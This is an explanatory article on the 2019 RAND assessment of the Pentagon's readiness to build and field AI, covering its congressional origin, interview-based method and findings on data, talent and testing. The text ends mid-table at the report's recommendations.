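# The 2019 RAND Assessment of the Pentagon's AI Posture, Led by Danielle Tarraf

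## How Congress ordered the study and RAND received it, August 2018 to January 2019

*The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, assesses how well the US Department of Defense (DoD) could build or buy artificial intelligence (AI), test it, field it and sustain it on a large scale. "Posture" is the report's word for that readiness. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California, published the largely unfavorable assessment in December 2019. In August 2018, Congress had required a senior DoD official to study AI and report within a year, under Section 238(e) of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019. Four months later, DoD's new AI center asked RAND to do the work.

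Danielle Tarraf, a senior information scientist at RAND, led the team. Her field is control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system on course by measuring its behavior and correcting it. Before joining RAND, she taught electrical and computer engineering at Johns Hopkins University.

### The law and the department in 2018

A National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending; separate appropriations acts provide the money. The House and the Senate each write a version, and a conference committee with members from both negotiates the final text. The fiscal year 2019 act was in line with a budget agreement of $716 billion for national defense, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY19 NDAA Conference Report Summary*. President Trump signed the act on August 13, 2018.

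By then DoD was already using AI in war. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), published that April, described algorithms that helped identify targets faster in Iraq and Syria, along with research on intelligence analysis, logistics, cyberspace operations, command and control, and autonomous vehicles. According to Tarraf and colleagues, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, DoD's agency for long-shot research, had funded AI work for more than five decades. But the strategic setting had changed. The 2018 National Defense Strategy made long-term competition with China and Russia DoD's main priority, and AI looked like a technology that could decide such a competition.

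On June 27, 2018, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan announced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in a memorandum. The center was meant to be the focal point of DoD's AI work and to spread AI through the department, but it did not have enough authority for that role. Its director was Lieutenant General John N. T. "Jack" Shanahan of the Air Force, who shares a surname with the deputy secretary. The JAIC, which would later take up the study, was only weeks old when Congress finished its AI provisions that summer.

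### What Section 238(e) required

Section 238 directed the Secretary of Defense to coordinate DoD's efforts to develop AI and bring it into operational use. Subsection (b) required the Secretary to designate one senior official with principal responsibility for that coordination. Subsection (e) assigned the study to this official.

The official had to complete the study and report to the congressional defense committees within one year of enactment, by August 13, 2019. According to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018), the Secretary also had one year to name the official. DoD could therefore have met the deadline for naming the official and left that person no time for the study.

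The subject was broad: "past and current advances in artificial intelligence and the future of the discipline", together with the means of advancing the discipline to meet DoD's needs. The official had to consult experts inside DoD, in other federal agencies, in universities and in the commercial sector, and also any advisory committee of the Secretary's that the Secretary thought suitable. Tarraf and colleagues reprint the clause in full. Its five required elements were:

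- (A) a comprehensive, national-level review of advances in AI, machine learning and related technologies relevant to DoD and the armed forces, and of DoD's "competitiveness" in them;
- (B) near-term recommendations that the Secretary could act on to secure and keep a technical advantage, including better ways to organize DoD for AI, to educate, recruit and retain talent, and to make use of research investments and commercial progress;
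- (C) recommendations on department-wide data standards and on incentives to share open training data (the examples from which machine-learning systems learn), including data for research on systems that join AI with human teams;
- (D) recommendations on how DoD should work with other agencies that would be involved with AI;
- (E) recommendations for legislation, including better ways to fund and organize DoD.

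Element (A) calls for a survey of a fast-moving science, while most of the rest is management advice, which is a strange mixture for one report. The clause gives neither priority, so whoever did the study would have to decide how much of the report each deserved.

### How the clause took shape

The mixture arose because the House and the Senate had started from different ideas. The House Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities' *H.R. 5515—FY19 National Defense Authorization Bill*, drafted in early May 2018, proposed a review of AI by the Secretary, carried out through the Defense Innovation Board (DIB), an outside advisory committee to DoD's leaders, and the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. An initial report would be due in 180 days and a full one in a year. The subcommittee also proposed a standing council on AI policy and oversight, led by the same Under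 Secretary.

The Senate preferred a single coordinator. Section 226 of the U.S. Senate's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), passed on June 18, gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to name a senior official and gave that official a year to study the future of AI as it related to DoD's missions. The bill's list of elements for the study was shorter than the one that became law.

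| Subject of the study | House subcommittee text, May 2018 | Senate bill, June 2018 | Section 238(e) as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or body responsible | Secretary, through the DIB and an Under Secretary | Designated senior official | Designated senior official |
| Advances in AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DoD's competitiveness | Yes | No | Yes |
| How to organize DoD for AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
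| Talent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data standards and sharing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Work with other agencies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proposals for legislation | Yes | No | Yes |

Negotiators settled the differences in July. *Conference Report (H. Rept. 115–863)* (2018), in the Congressional Record for July 23, contains the agreed bill, and a joint explanatory statement from the U.S. Congress (2018) explains it provision by provision. Section 238 came from the Senate's Section 226 and its companion, Section 5201, which together covered coordination and research on human-machine teaming. The House accepted these with an amendment that added a definition of AI and guidance on governance and oversight, and changed the reporting requirements and timelines. The negotiators dropped the House's review and its council, saying that other parts of the act dealt with AI progress and governance.

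The explanatory statement does not give the source of individual phrases, but comparing the texts suggests that the House review was incorporated into the Senate's clause. The items on competitiveness, talent, data standards and legislation are all in the House draft and absent from the Senate's study clause, and several reappear in the law almost word for word. The enacted definition of AI, as given in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, also closely matches the subcommittee's, including the phrase "embodied robot that achieves goals using perception". Element (C)'s mention of human teams may have come from the Senate's Section 5201, but this is a guess based on the subject matter.

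Section 1051 of the act, which created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), uses some of the same language. LittleSis, a website that tracks organizations, quotes the commission's charge to weigh the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI, machine learning and related technologies. Section 238(e) uses the same phrase about "the discipline." Both provisions also call for the work to "comprehensively address" national security needs, but the commission had to consider the needs of the United States, while the DoD official had to consider the needs and requirements of the department.

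The phrase appears even earlier, in the House subcommittee's draft review, so a common source is likely. The section numbers are easy to confuse because they changed between versions. The subcommittee's draft review was Section 1051. In the bill that went to conference, the review was Section 1052 and the commission was Section 1050A. In the final act, the commission became Section 1051. AIP credits the commission to Representative Elise Stefanik, who chaired the subcommittee.

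The institutions were quite different despite the shared wording. The NSCAI was an independent body, and members of Congress and the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce chose its 15 commissioners. C4ISRNET, a defense technology news site, reported in July 2018 that the commission would have to give the President and Congress an initial report within 180 days, then annual public reports. Section 238(e) called for one report from one official inside DoD and did not require that official to publish it.

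### From the designated official to RAND

The JAIC commissioned the 2019 report, though some short descriptions name Congress or DoD instead. Tarraf and colleagues list the JAIC as the sponsor and write that its director, General Shanahan, asked RAND's National Defense Research Institute (NDRI) in December 2018 for an independent assessment of DoD's posture in AI "in the spirit of" Section 238(e). Calling it a DoD study is correct but loose, since the JAIC was part of DoD. Congress required a study but did not choose who would do it.

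Section 238(e) names no contractor, research center or advisory group, although Congress was willing to name an outside body elsewhere in the act. Section 255, on electronic warfare, came from a Senate provision that required DoD to engage JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, for an independent assessment. Loose descriptions of the Section 238(e) duty appeared early. An opening statement at a House hearing after enactment said the act directed the Secretary to conduct the national review, and left out the designated official.

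General Shanahan was not yet DoD's senior official for AI coordination when he approached RAND in December 2018. Tarraf and colleagues report that DoD had designated him "as of October 2019", most of a year into the study. He was therefore not personally responsible to Congress for the study when he requested it. This may be why he invoked the spirit of the clause rather than the clause itself, but neither he nor RAND has publicly explained the wording.

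It was also not obvious from the bills that the job would go to the JAIC. The conference negotiators described the Senate's AI provisions as work for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, but the JAIC belonged to the office of DoD's Chief Information Officer. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2019), the record of a hearing that March, lists General Shanahan under that office. Still, in August 2018 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged that Section 238 "aligns nicely" with the JAIC's purpose, while noting that the law had the broader research mandate (CNAS, 2018).

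The report's account of its origins does not include the reason for choosing RAND, and no other published explanation is known. RAND's National Defense Research Institute (NDRI) is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a private nonprofit body that does long-term research for a government sponsor. Its sponsors include the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Navy and Marine Corps, the combatant commands, and DoD's agencies and intelligence organizations. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchasing, reserves such centers for long-term needs that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. It gives them unusual access to government data and in return requires them to work in the public interest, objectively, independently, and without conflicts of interest.

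NDRI was probably a convenient choice because the JAIC needed a department-wide study within months, and NDRI already worked under contract with DoD and had access to its data and contacts across it. Federal law also lets agencies place work with an FFRDC without full and open competition. These reasons explain the choice of an FFRDC better than the choice of RAND, since the Institute for Defense Analyses, for example, is also a nonprofit that runs an FFRDC for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Nothing public shows whether the JAIC considered it.

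This arrangement affects how far the result can be trusted, because an institute that depends on DoD sponsorship was assessing DoD at the request of a DoD office whose own powers and budget were part of the review. FFRDC rules are meant to make such work credible, but the sponsor can still influence what a study covers, and the JAIC did so in at least two places.

### The meeting of January 11, 2019

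RAND began work on the study on December 21, 2018. On January 11, 2019, the principal investigator and other RAND staff met the congressional staffers responsible for drafting the legislation to ask about the origin and purpose of Section 238(e). The staffers' answers, as Tarraf and colleagues report them, considerably narrowed a broad assignment.

The most important change concerned the word "competitiveness" in element (A). The staffers explicitly advised that the study should look inward, at whether DoD was in the right position to build and buy AI, and the JAIC gave the same guidance. Tarraf and colleagues concede that the language "seems to suggest" DoD's standing against China and Russia, which is the natural reading. The House draft gives the staffers' reading some support, because its item on competitiveness continues with "matters pertaining to public-private partnerships and investments",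 which are questions about how DoD runs its own affairs. Element (B) is evidence against their reading, because it refers to securing and maintaining a "technical advantage", which implies a comparison with rivals.

Congress had ordered the foreign comparison separately, in Section 247 of the same act, which required the Defense Intelligence Agency to report on how American capabilities in emerging technologies compared with those of adversaries. The Senate provision behind it gave AI as an example. There is no record of whether the staffers had Section 247 in mind when they gave their advice. Because of that advice, the RAND report was not designed to determine whether the United States was ahead of or behind China in military AI, and it cannot be used to settle that question.

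The staffers asked RAND to keep its review of technical advances above the level of individual programs. They already had plenty of reports on current AI technologies and their possible military uses, and did not want another. This request too departs somewhat from the text, since a "comprehensive and national-level review" of advances sounds much like such a report. They said more "myth busting" might be useful. They also asked for a method that later teams could apply to other technologies, and stressed that the assessment should be independent.

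The staffers' guidance has no legal force, but they drafted the statute's language, so it is good evidence of what they intended. However, the only detailed account of the meeting is RAND's, and RAND had an interest in being given a task it could finish on time.

From the clause and this guidance the team drew three objectives:

1. Assess the state of AI relevant to DoD and correct misconceptions about it.
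2. Carry out an independent, introspective assessment of DoD's posture for AI.
3. Recommend internal DoD actions, external engagements, and possible legislative or regulatory changes to improve that posture.

The assessment was to cover almost everything DoD would need to use AI across the department. The team would organize it under six dimensions and rely heavily on interviews. At the sponsor's direction, the study excluded ethical principles and guidelines, because DoD had asked the DIB in July 2018 to propose principles for the ethical use of AI. RAND could still answer Section 238(e) in full, since its five elements do not mention ethics. The Senate's bill included ethical and legal policy among the official's general duties, separate from the study, and CNAS's summary indicates that Section 238 as enacted also called for such policies. RAND's assessment of DoD's "posture" therefore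 omits a large part of what the department needed to use AI responsibly, which was left to the DIB.

The report was originally due to Congress on August 13, 2019, exactly a year after the President signed the act. DoD asked for more time, and the deadline moved to November 26. Tarraf and colleagues put the effective study period at nine months. The statutory deadline applied to RAND's report, which shows that the report was meant for the committees that had asked for a study, whatever "in the spirit of" meant in December 2018.

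## How the team gathered and weighed its evidence, February to September 2019

The team first had to decide what to examine. Section 238 defined AI but also told the Secretary of Defense to write another definition for DoD's own use, and Tarraf and colleagues avoided relying on either. They asked how ready DoD was for "a set of technologies falling under the broad AI umbrella", and then worked out what they would need to know to answer.

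### The six dimensions

After guidance from the congressional staffers and the JAIC, they settled on six dimensions:

| Dimension | What the team examined |
|---|---|
| Organization | DoD's vision, strategy and committed resources; its structures; who holds which mandate and authority |
| Advancement | Research, development and prototyping, and the methods for checking that a system works |
| Adoption | Buying, fielding and maintaining mature technology, and changing doctrine, tactics and business processes to make good use of it |
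| Innovation | The internal culture for new ideas, and the ways of bringing in ideas and people from outside |
| Data | Data as a resource, the rules for collecting and using them, and the storage, computing and communications they need |
| Talent | The people needed to develop, buy, sustain and operate AI, and how DoD recruits, keeps and trains them |

Of the six dimensions, only data is specific to AI, because the machine-learning methods behind recent progress depend on large collections of examples. The other five could be used to assess any technology, which met the staffers' request for a reusable method. A department that wanted a new kind of ship's engine, for example, would still need a strategy, research, a way to buy and maintain the engine, some openness to outside ideas, and skilled people. The dimensions are broad, and the team set no scale or threshold for a good posture on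 any of them, so its verdicts are qualitative judgments.

The team began by treating advancement and adoption as separate dimensions, following DoD's usual model, in which the department develops a technology, then buys it, then maintains it. But interviewees described AI work as a loop in which developers build and train a system, deploy it, learn from its users and train it again, so Tarraf and colleagues discuss the two dimensions together in their findings. They did not address which AI technologies DoD should pursue. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), a short summary of the study, describes that question as outside their mandate.

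### The people interviewed

The team drew its evidence from interviews in government, interviews outside it, six historical case studies, and a review of DoD's AI spending. A subteam handled each of these efforts, which ran roughly in parallel. The team relied most on the interviews. It conducted 102, with 59 in DoD, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry, and nine at universities.

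Inside DoD, the team looked for leaders responsible for each dimension and tried to find people of similar rank and role in each service. This was harder in the Navy and Marine Corps, which are structured differently from the Army and Air Force. The team's list of organizations includes the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into DoD, the services' research laboratories, and the JAIC itself, as well as the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the NSCAI outside DoD. Tarraf and colleagues say they met potential users of every kind of AI, but they list no command responsible for fighting in a particular region. The only combatant command they list is Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo.

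The team chose six universities with top-ranked graduate programs and a visible presence in AI, including Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It added Cornell Tech for its unusual mix of technology and business education. In industry, it spoke to technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA; weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing; and two consulting firms, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group.

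The team also interviewed three investment banks (Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley) and two hospitals (the Cleveland Clinic and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center). The banks use AI for a wide range of purposes, and the team saw a parallel with DoD's range, from office systems to combat. Hospitals, like DoD, have a patchwork of computer systems from many contractors, and some have set up centers where AI researchers work beside the doctors who will use their products. These are sensible reasons to expect useful comparisons, although DoD, unlike banks and hospitals, has to plan for enemies trying to destroy its equipment.

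The team conducted 91 of its 102 interviews in person and 11 by telephone. Of the telephone interviews, eight were with people in industry, two in other federal agencies and one in DoD. Appendix A, which describes the method in detail, does not list site visits as a separate source of evidence. The team drew its documents from the case studies, the budget data and the published literature, which it consulted "opportunistically".

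### The case studies and the spending review

To choose the case studies, the team asked RAND colleagues for examples of DoD or a similar agency preparing for a new kind of capability. It then picked six that it could finish in the time available:

- DoD's history with AI
- DoD's history of software development
- its preparation for cyber operations
- the "offset strategy" of the 1970s, which tried to counter larger Soviet-led forces with better technology
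- the spread of drones after 2001
- Big Safari, an Air Force organization that quickly modifies aircraft for reconnaissance

The reading behind them varied a good deal, from 51 sources on cyber to five sources and some personal correspondence on Big Safari.

The case study of AI begins in the 1950s. DoD was the main funder of American AI research for the rest of the century, and in the 1960s DARPA, then called ARPA, backed "people, not projects", often without asking for specific results. Disappointment followed. A 1966 review found that machine translation was no faster, cheaper or more accurate than human translators. In 1971 the agency began a five-year, $3 million program on speech recognition. Researchers demonstrated three systems in 1976, but they and the agency's administrators disagreed about whether the systems had met the target, because nobody had fully specified the test at the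 start.

In 1983 DARPA took nearly the opposite approach with its Strategic Computing Program, which tied basic research to particular military applications and tried to schedule when each would be ready. The program brought much more money into AI and produced more trained researchers, but its technical goals were far too ambitious. Commercial investors lost interest in AI around 1987, and DoD did somewhat later.

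Tarraf and colleagues concluded that DoD should keep its expectations realistic and not try to force progress by scheduling the use of immature technology. They also advised against committing too early to one technique, since even experts had been bad at predicting which tasks would be easy. The history supports all of this advice. The speech program also supports the narrower lesson of agreeing on the test before starting the work, and the team cites this history when it asks DoD for baselines and metrics.

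To limit bias, the team gave the case-study researchers material on common biases, told them to look for critical as well as favorable sources, and had colleagues informally review early drafts. It did not compare the cases, because that would have required a theory and a set of cases to test it. The more serious weakness is that none of the lessons listed in Appendix D is labeled "innovation" or "data", although the team picked the cases to cover all six dimensions. For those two dimensions, it had to rely mainly on interviews.

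The spending review was the only quantitative part of the study. DoD's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation supplied raw figures for each program from its data requests for the 2019 and 2020 budgets. The JAIC was particularly interested in the scope and balance of DoD's AI investments. Outside readers cannot check the review because its method, findings and recommendations are in an annex that is not public. The data were probably imperfect, because DoD had no agreed rule for what counted as AI spending and did not account separately for AI that formed a small part of a larger weapon or platform.

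Breaking Defense, a defense news site, wrote in December 2019 that the public version gave only one figure for AI-specific activity, $15 million. That was the yearly cost above which other parts of DoD had to coordinate an AI initiative with the JAIC.

### From an hour's conversation to a finding

The team wrote four to eight broad questions for each dimension and turned them into protocols, or prepared sets of questions, for different kinds of interviewee. A member of RAND's Survey Research Group checked the protocols to weed out yes-or-no questions. Interviewers then adapted the relevant protocol to the interviewee's job, such as acquisition official in one of the services, and sent a short note in advance with a paragraph about the study and about half a dozen topics.

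Each interview lasted about an hour and concentrated on one or two dimensions. At least two people from RAND took part, one to take notes, and they could depart from the protocol if an official had something more interesting to say. They did not record the interviews because they wanted candid answers. They also promised not to name or quote officials or attribute remarks to their organizations, and to publish only a list of the organizations. The promise probably made people franker, but it also means a reader cannot tell whether several complaints about the same problem came from several organizations or from one.

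The team put its notes, several hundred pages in all, into Dedoose, a program for attaching labels, or codes, to passages of text and retrieving all the passages with a given code. It arranged the codes as a tree with eight main branches: the six dimensions, one branch for what interviewees meant by AI, and one for legislation. The main interviewer assigned passages to the branches. The researcher leading each dimension then read its passages from every interview and added more detailed codes, such as those for the reasons promising research never becomes a usable product. Finally, the leads wrote memos on themes they noticed.

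Researchers who code interviews often have two people code the same text separately and measure how much they agree, a check known as intercoder reliability. Tarraf and colleagues write that they "did not have to worry" about this because for each dimension only one person, the lead, used the detailed codes. This prevented two colleagues from applying the same detailed code in different ways, but it does not show that a second person would have coded the same notes as the lead did. Inconsistencies could also still arise in the first step, in which different interviewers sorted passages into the main branches.

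Interviewees did not all get the same questions, so counting their opinions would not have settled much. The team tried to raise the meaning of AI in 75 of the 102 interviews, but it asked only 21 interviewees whether DoD would benefit from a single definition. Eleven said yes, six said no and four had mixed feelings. The team still concluded that a single definition was unlikely to help DoD keep track of its AI investments and talent.

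The team departed most clearly from common opinion on verification, which means showing that a system does what its designers intended. Many interviewees confused verifying an AI system with verifying ordinary software, a view that Tarraf and colleagues call "incorrect but nonetheless prevalent" in Appendix A. (In the main text they attribute it only to "some" interviewees.) They argue that checking software is a small part of the job, partly because a machine-learning system also depends on its training data, which need checking too. In the CDA Institute interview *The Digital Battlefield*, Tarraf compares some deep-learning systems to a wheel that performs well only on flat ground indoors, between 69 and 71 degrees Fahrenheit. She adds that nobody yet knows whether other conditions matter too. A system can fail in this way even if its code has no errors.

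The team was right on this point, and a tally of interviews would have misled it. But its members used the same discretion throughout to decide which recurring opinions were correct, which rare ones deserved attention, and which lessons from business applied to DoD. They acknowledge this but give few examples, so it is hard to know how often their own views determined the outcome.

### Gaps in the evidence

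The team did not interview the national laboratories, the intelligence agencies, other FFRDCs or university-affiliated research centers. The team concedes that the research centers might have had something to contribute. The list of organizations, however, includes the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research arm of the intelligence community, and Tarraf and colleagues do not explain the inconsistency.

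The team wanted to speak to more companies, including more weapons makers, but could not get the interviews. The list of interviewees includes no young startups, although the report discusses the difficulty startups have in working with DoD. Many introductions came from RAND's leaders and their contacts in DoD, and some came from the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group. Tarraf and colleagues accept that relying on people who were available may have biased the sample. It probably included too many people who already dealt with DoD and too few who had decided against it.

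The report also gives two dates for the first government interview, April 3, 2019, in the main text and February 27 in Appendix A. The last was on August 29 in both. Breaking Defense reported that all 102 interviews took place from April to August, but those in industry and universities ran from May 15 to September 3. The difference in start dates probably has little effect on the conclusions, since both dates fall after DoD released the summary of its AI strategy in February. It matters more for anyone using the report to date a detail about the JAIC, which was changing quickly that year.

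A larger limit was that the team assumed DoD needed to use AI across the whole department and did not test whether a few well-chosen systems would serve better. It based this assumption on the language of Section 238 and on a DIB recommendation that described AI as transformational. The same recommendation had proposed a central DoD organization for AI, and DoD later created the JAIC. The study's starting point therefore rested partly on the argument for creating an organization like the JAIC.

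### How independent was the study?

The JAIC paid for the study, which recommended strengthening the JAIC. The RAND team depended on voluntary interviews and had no fixed standard to check DoD against, so "independent auditor", the term used by the government technology news site FedScoop, is too strong. Breaking Defense more cautiously described RAND as highly respected but "not known for challenging the fundamental premises" of DoD's questions. The study fits that description because it did not test the assumption about scaling AI.

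The JAIC was also involved in the study. Its director of strategic engagement and policy was the study's official contact, and the team interviewed JAIC staff and discussed parts of its analysis with the center at interim reviews.

The study had some safeguards. The congressional staffers had insisted on an independent assessment, and RAND sent the draft to an outside reviewer, Frank Kendall, who had been DoD's top acquisition official until January 2017 and did not work for the JAIC. His comments are not public. Three RAND colleagues also reviewed the draft, but the acknowledgments show that two of them had helped with the study.

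The report's open criticism of DoD is weaker evidence of the team's independence than it might seem, because the JAIC had every reason to welcome the complaint that DoD's leaders had given it too little power. So did Dana Deasy, the Chief Information Officer, whose office included the JAIC and who called the report a "thorough and thoughtful critique", according to Breaking Defense. Better evidence is that the team also criticized the JAIC for having no five-year plan and no precise objective, reported that support for its chosen projects varied widely across DoD, and offered an alternative that would have given the center less power and needed no new law.

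There is little doubt that the JAIC lacked authority, whoever paid for the study. Breaking Defense also reported that the center could offer the services guidance but not direct them. The case for giving it more power is weaker. DoD interviewees disagreed widely about what the JAIC should be, so the team relied on management literature and industry interviews, including one person's remark that early centralization had been key to success. Tarraf and colleagues concede that DoD, with its historically independent services, may be more like a conglomerate than a large company, which makes the lessons from business harder to apply.

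## What the December 2019 report found and recommended

RAND published the assessment on December 17, 2019, according to C4ISRNET. The team concluded that AI was nearly ready for wide use in DoD's offices but years away from wide use in combat, and that DoD was poorly prepared for either. Its 11 recommendations follow from those two judgments.

### The technology as it stood in 2019

Most of the excitement about AI at the time came from deep learning. A deep learning program has many layers of simple calculations, which it adjusts to fit a large set of examples, and it then looks for similar patterns in new data. In the most successful applications, people had labeled the examples first. For example, a program learned to recognize trucks from thousands of pictures marked "truck". Training took a great deal of data and computing power, much more than running the finished program.

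Tarraf and colleagues credited deep learning with breakthroughs in handling images, speech and text. They were more doubtful about deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from rewards that may come much later. Such programs had beaten champions at Go and the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. But training them was inefficient, researchers had trouble reproducing results, and it was unclear how much would carry over from games to real life.

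The team also corrected a misunderstanding about the word "learning". These systems learned from stored data before anyone used them and did not keep learning in the field. Engineers might have to retrain a system every few days, or even hours, to keep it accurate.

Four factors, in the team's account, determine how hard a given use of AI will be for DoD:

- how much control DoD has over the environment in which the system works
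- how much data, computing power and communication bandwidth it can count on
- how fast the system must produce an answer
- how bad a failure would be, and whether DoD could recover from it

The team thought that in 2019 it was feasible for a program to find cats in pictures from the web, but perhaps not to find missile launchers in satellite images during a battle. The two programs may look much the same to a user, but the cat program can run in the Pentagon on a ready-made collection of labeled pictures, with no hurry and little at stake. The launcher program has to work in real time, with less data.

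The factors are independent in principle but tend to vary together, so the team could sort DoD's uses of AI into three overlapping categories. The health-records example and the exact spans of years come from the 2021 summary by Tarraf and colleagues.

| Category | Typical conditions | Example | Expected time to use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | Controlled setting, ample resources, slow pace, recoverable failures | Managing health records at military hospitals | Up to five years |
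| Mission-support AI | Between the other two | Project Maven, which helps analysts search video from drones | Five to ten years |
| Operational AI | Changing and hostile setting, scarce resources, fast pace, grave failures | The Aegis Combat System, which defends warships | More than ten years |

The times are counted from 2019, assume steady investment, and refer to use across DoD, not to the first working system. The team thought electronic warfare might move faster because it is already digital, as might any use in which a faulty system would be better than none. The table includes Aegis, which the Navy had used for decades, because the forecast is about recent advances, above all deep learning, and not the older kinds of automation already used in combat.

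The order of the categories has better support than the number of years. In 15 government interviews, people with technical backgrounds said enterprise AI was closest to use and operational AI furthest away. In three interviews, people noted easy early gains in all three categories, but nobody expected operational AI to reach wide use first. The team adopted the five-year windows for simplicity, based on the planning habits of the companies it interviewed. Tarraf and colleagues call the resulting timeline a "rough rule of thumb".

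Even enterprise AI would not be easy to spread. DoD would have to collect and share data, train staff, and decide which products to buy and which to build. Potential savings might not persuade an office to adopt a new system, because an office may lose any money it does not spend.

### Why commercial AI may not suit military needs

Companies had built most of the new systems for their own customers, and a product that suited those customers could still serve DoD poorly. The team's main example involves a detector's precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, and its recall, the share of all real items that it finds. Lisa Porter, a senior DoD research official, had told a House hearing in December 2018 that commercial search favors precision. This makes sense for shoppers, who want a first page of relevant results and won't notice if others are left out.

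Suppose a set of images contains 20 missile launchers. One detector flags 12 objects, 11 of which are launchers, so its precision is 92 percent and its recall is 55 percent. Another flags 60 objects, 19 of which are launchers, so its precision is 32 percent and its recall is 95 percent. An analyst searching for launchers would want the second detector, because it misses one launcher while the first misses nine. The analyst would lose some time checking its 41 false alarms.

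This preference depends on a person checking each flagged object. If a weapon fired at whatever the detector flagged, 41 false alarms could be catastrophic.

The mismatch is also among the easier problems to fix, since engineers can often raise recall, while lowering precision, by having a detector flag objects it is less sure about. The team also raised two harder problems. Commercial systems generally rely on a connection to distant computers for retraining, which troops may not have, and there may be no large collection of battlefield images to train on. Small changes to an image could also fool deep-learning systems, and engineers often had to build each system by hand for a single task.

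### The verdict on DoD's posture

Tarraf and colleagues judged DoD's posture "significantly challenged" in all six dimensions, despite some positive signs. The evidence on organization is the easiest to check because much of it is public. In its AI strategy, DoD promised to transform every function of the department, but the public summary included no baselines (measurements of the starting point) or metrics for progress. The team called the strategy ambitious and far-reaching but complained that its progress could not be measured. C4ISRNET went too far when it concluded from the missing baselines and metrics that the Pentagon had no coherent strategy.

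The published Army and Air Force strategies had the same gap but different priorities, with the Army concentrating on AI for combat and the Air Force on data and infrastructure. A brigadier general led the Army's AI task force, while a captain was one of two leaders of the Air Force's team. Tarraf and colleagues took this as a sign that the Air Force was not making a serious effort to centralize.

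The JAIC could not order other parts of DoD to act (directive authority) or control their spending (budget authority), so it could keep a list of projects but could not stop or redirect one that conflicted with the strategy. Its first staff were mostly officers on six-month loans from the services, and at the time of the interviews it expected 70 percent turnover. Elsewhere in government, views on what the JAIC should be ranged from a small center of expertise to an agency with real power.

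Interviewees had specific complaints about data. Many DoD systems dated from a time when storage was scarce, so they kept only what someone needed immediately and often discarded the raw records that machine learning requires. Some officials resisted sharing data because of security worries, or because controlling it gave them influence. Interviewees said that getting access to a data set often took most of a year, and understanding it could take another six months. The team gives the example of an Army database that lists a number of tanks at a facility but might not explain whether it means working tanks, tanks assigned to a particular unit, or every tank on the site. Project Maven and a JAIC project on predicting equipment repairs had both found that data problems were a main barrier to progress. These findings are stronger evidence than the complaints alone because they came from attempts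 to build AI.

DoD also could not count its AI specialists because it had no AI occupation, so its records listed them as operations researchers, program analysts, scientists or engineers. The Army and Navy were considering an AI specialty for service members, but the Air Force and Marine Corps were not. Without a count, DoD could not determine how many more specialists it needed. Most interviewees agreed that it would struggle to match private-sector salaries and hiring speed, but many thought its mission and interesting problems could still attract people.

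The evidence on innovation is thinner. Researchers in the services' laboratories complained of short projects and inflexible money, and startups faced long and expensive contracting. Tarraf and colleagues conceded that these obstacles are not specific to AI. On advancement and adoption, they found that DoD's AI researchers learned of each other's work mainly through people they knew, and that developers had little or no regular contact with the people who would use their systems. Testing was the most serious problem in those two dimensions.

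### Verification, validation, testing and evaluation

Verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E) check whether a system works as designed and can be trusted. Verification and validation let designers trust their design. Testing and evaluation show managers whether the system meets its requirements and help users and operators decide whether to rely on it. The team judged that the methods available in 2019 were "nowhere close" to ensuring the performance and safety of AI, especially in safety-critical systems, where a failure can kill people.

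Engineers usually checked the control systems that keep machines such as aircraft stable by mathematical proof or simulation. Proof gives firm answers but becomes unmanageable for large systems. Simulation can handle large systems, but it is hard to know how much confidence the results deserve. Either can leave out something important about the real world. For machine learning, Tarraf and colleagues admit that it was not yet clear what verifying the training data would involve.

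In sixteen of the government interviews, interviewees noted that the field had no reliable methods of VVT&E for AI, and the technical interviewees agreed that existing methods could not guarantee performance in safety-critical situations. One of them suspected that the big technology companies had better methods and kept them secret, but the team's interviews in industry did not support this. Only one technical interviewee thought DoD should take more risks with systems whose safety it could not guarantee. Two pointed out that engineers would have to repeat the checks each time they retrained a system. A check that takes weeks is therefore useless for a system that is retrained every few hours.

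All eight interviewees who were asked about deliberate attacks on AI systems considered them a serious problem with no clear technical solution.

Several people in industry proposed monitoring a system in real time and stepping in when it goes wrong. Tarraf and colleagues reply that this works only if operators can spot the fault early enough, the damage is manageable, and they can switch the system off. A bank can often meet all three conditions, since it can halt a faulty trading program and absorb the loss. A warship under missile attack may meet none, because the crew has seconds to notice a fault and switching off the defense leaves the ship exposed. Monitoring could still be useful for enterprise AI, where the conditions are more likely to hold.

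The finding is convincing, but it is odd to count it against DoD in particular, since nobody else had solved the problem either. DoD was at a disadvantage because it had more uses for AI in which a failure would be deadly.

### The 11 recommendations

Tarraf and colleagues made four strategic recommendations, which call for a major effort or institutional change, and seven tactical ones, which are more limited.

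| Subject | Strategic | Tactical |
|---|---|---|
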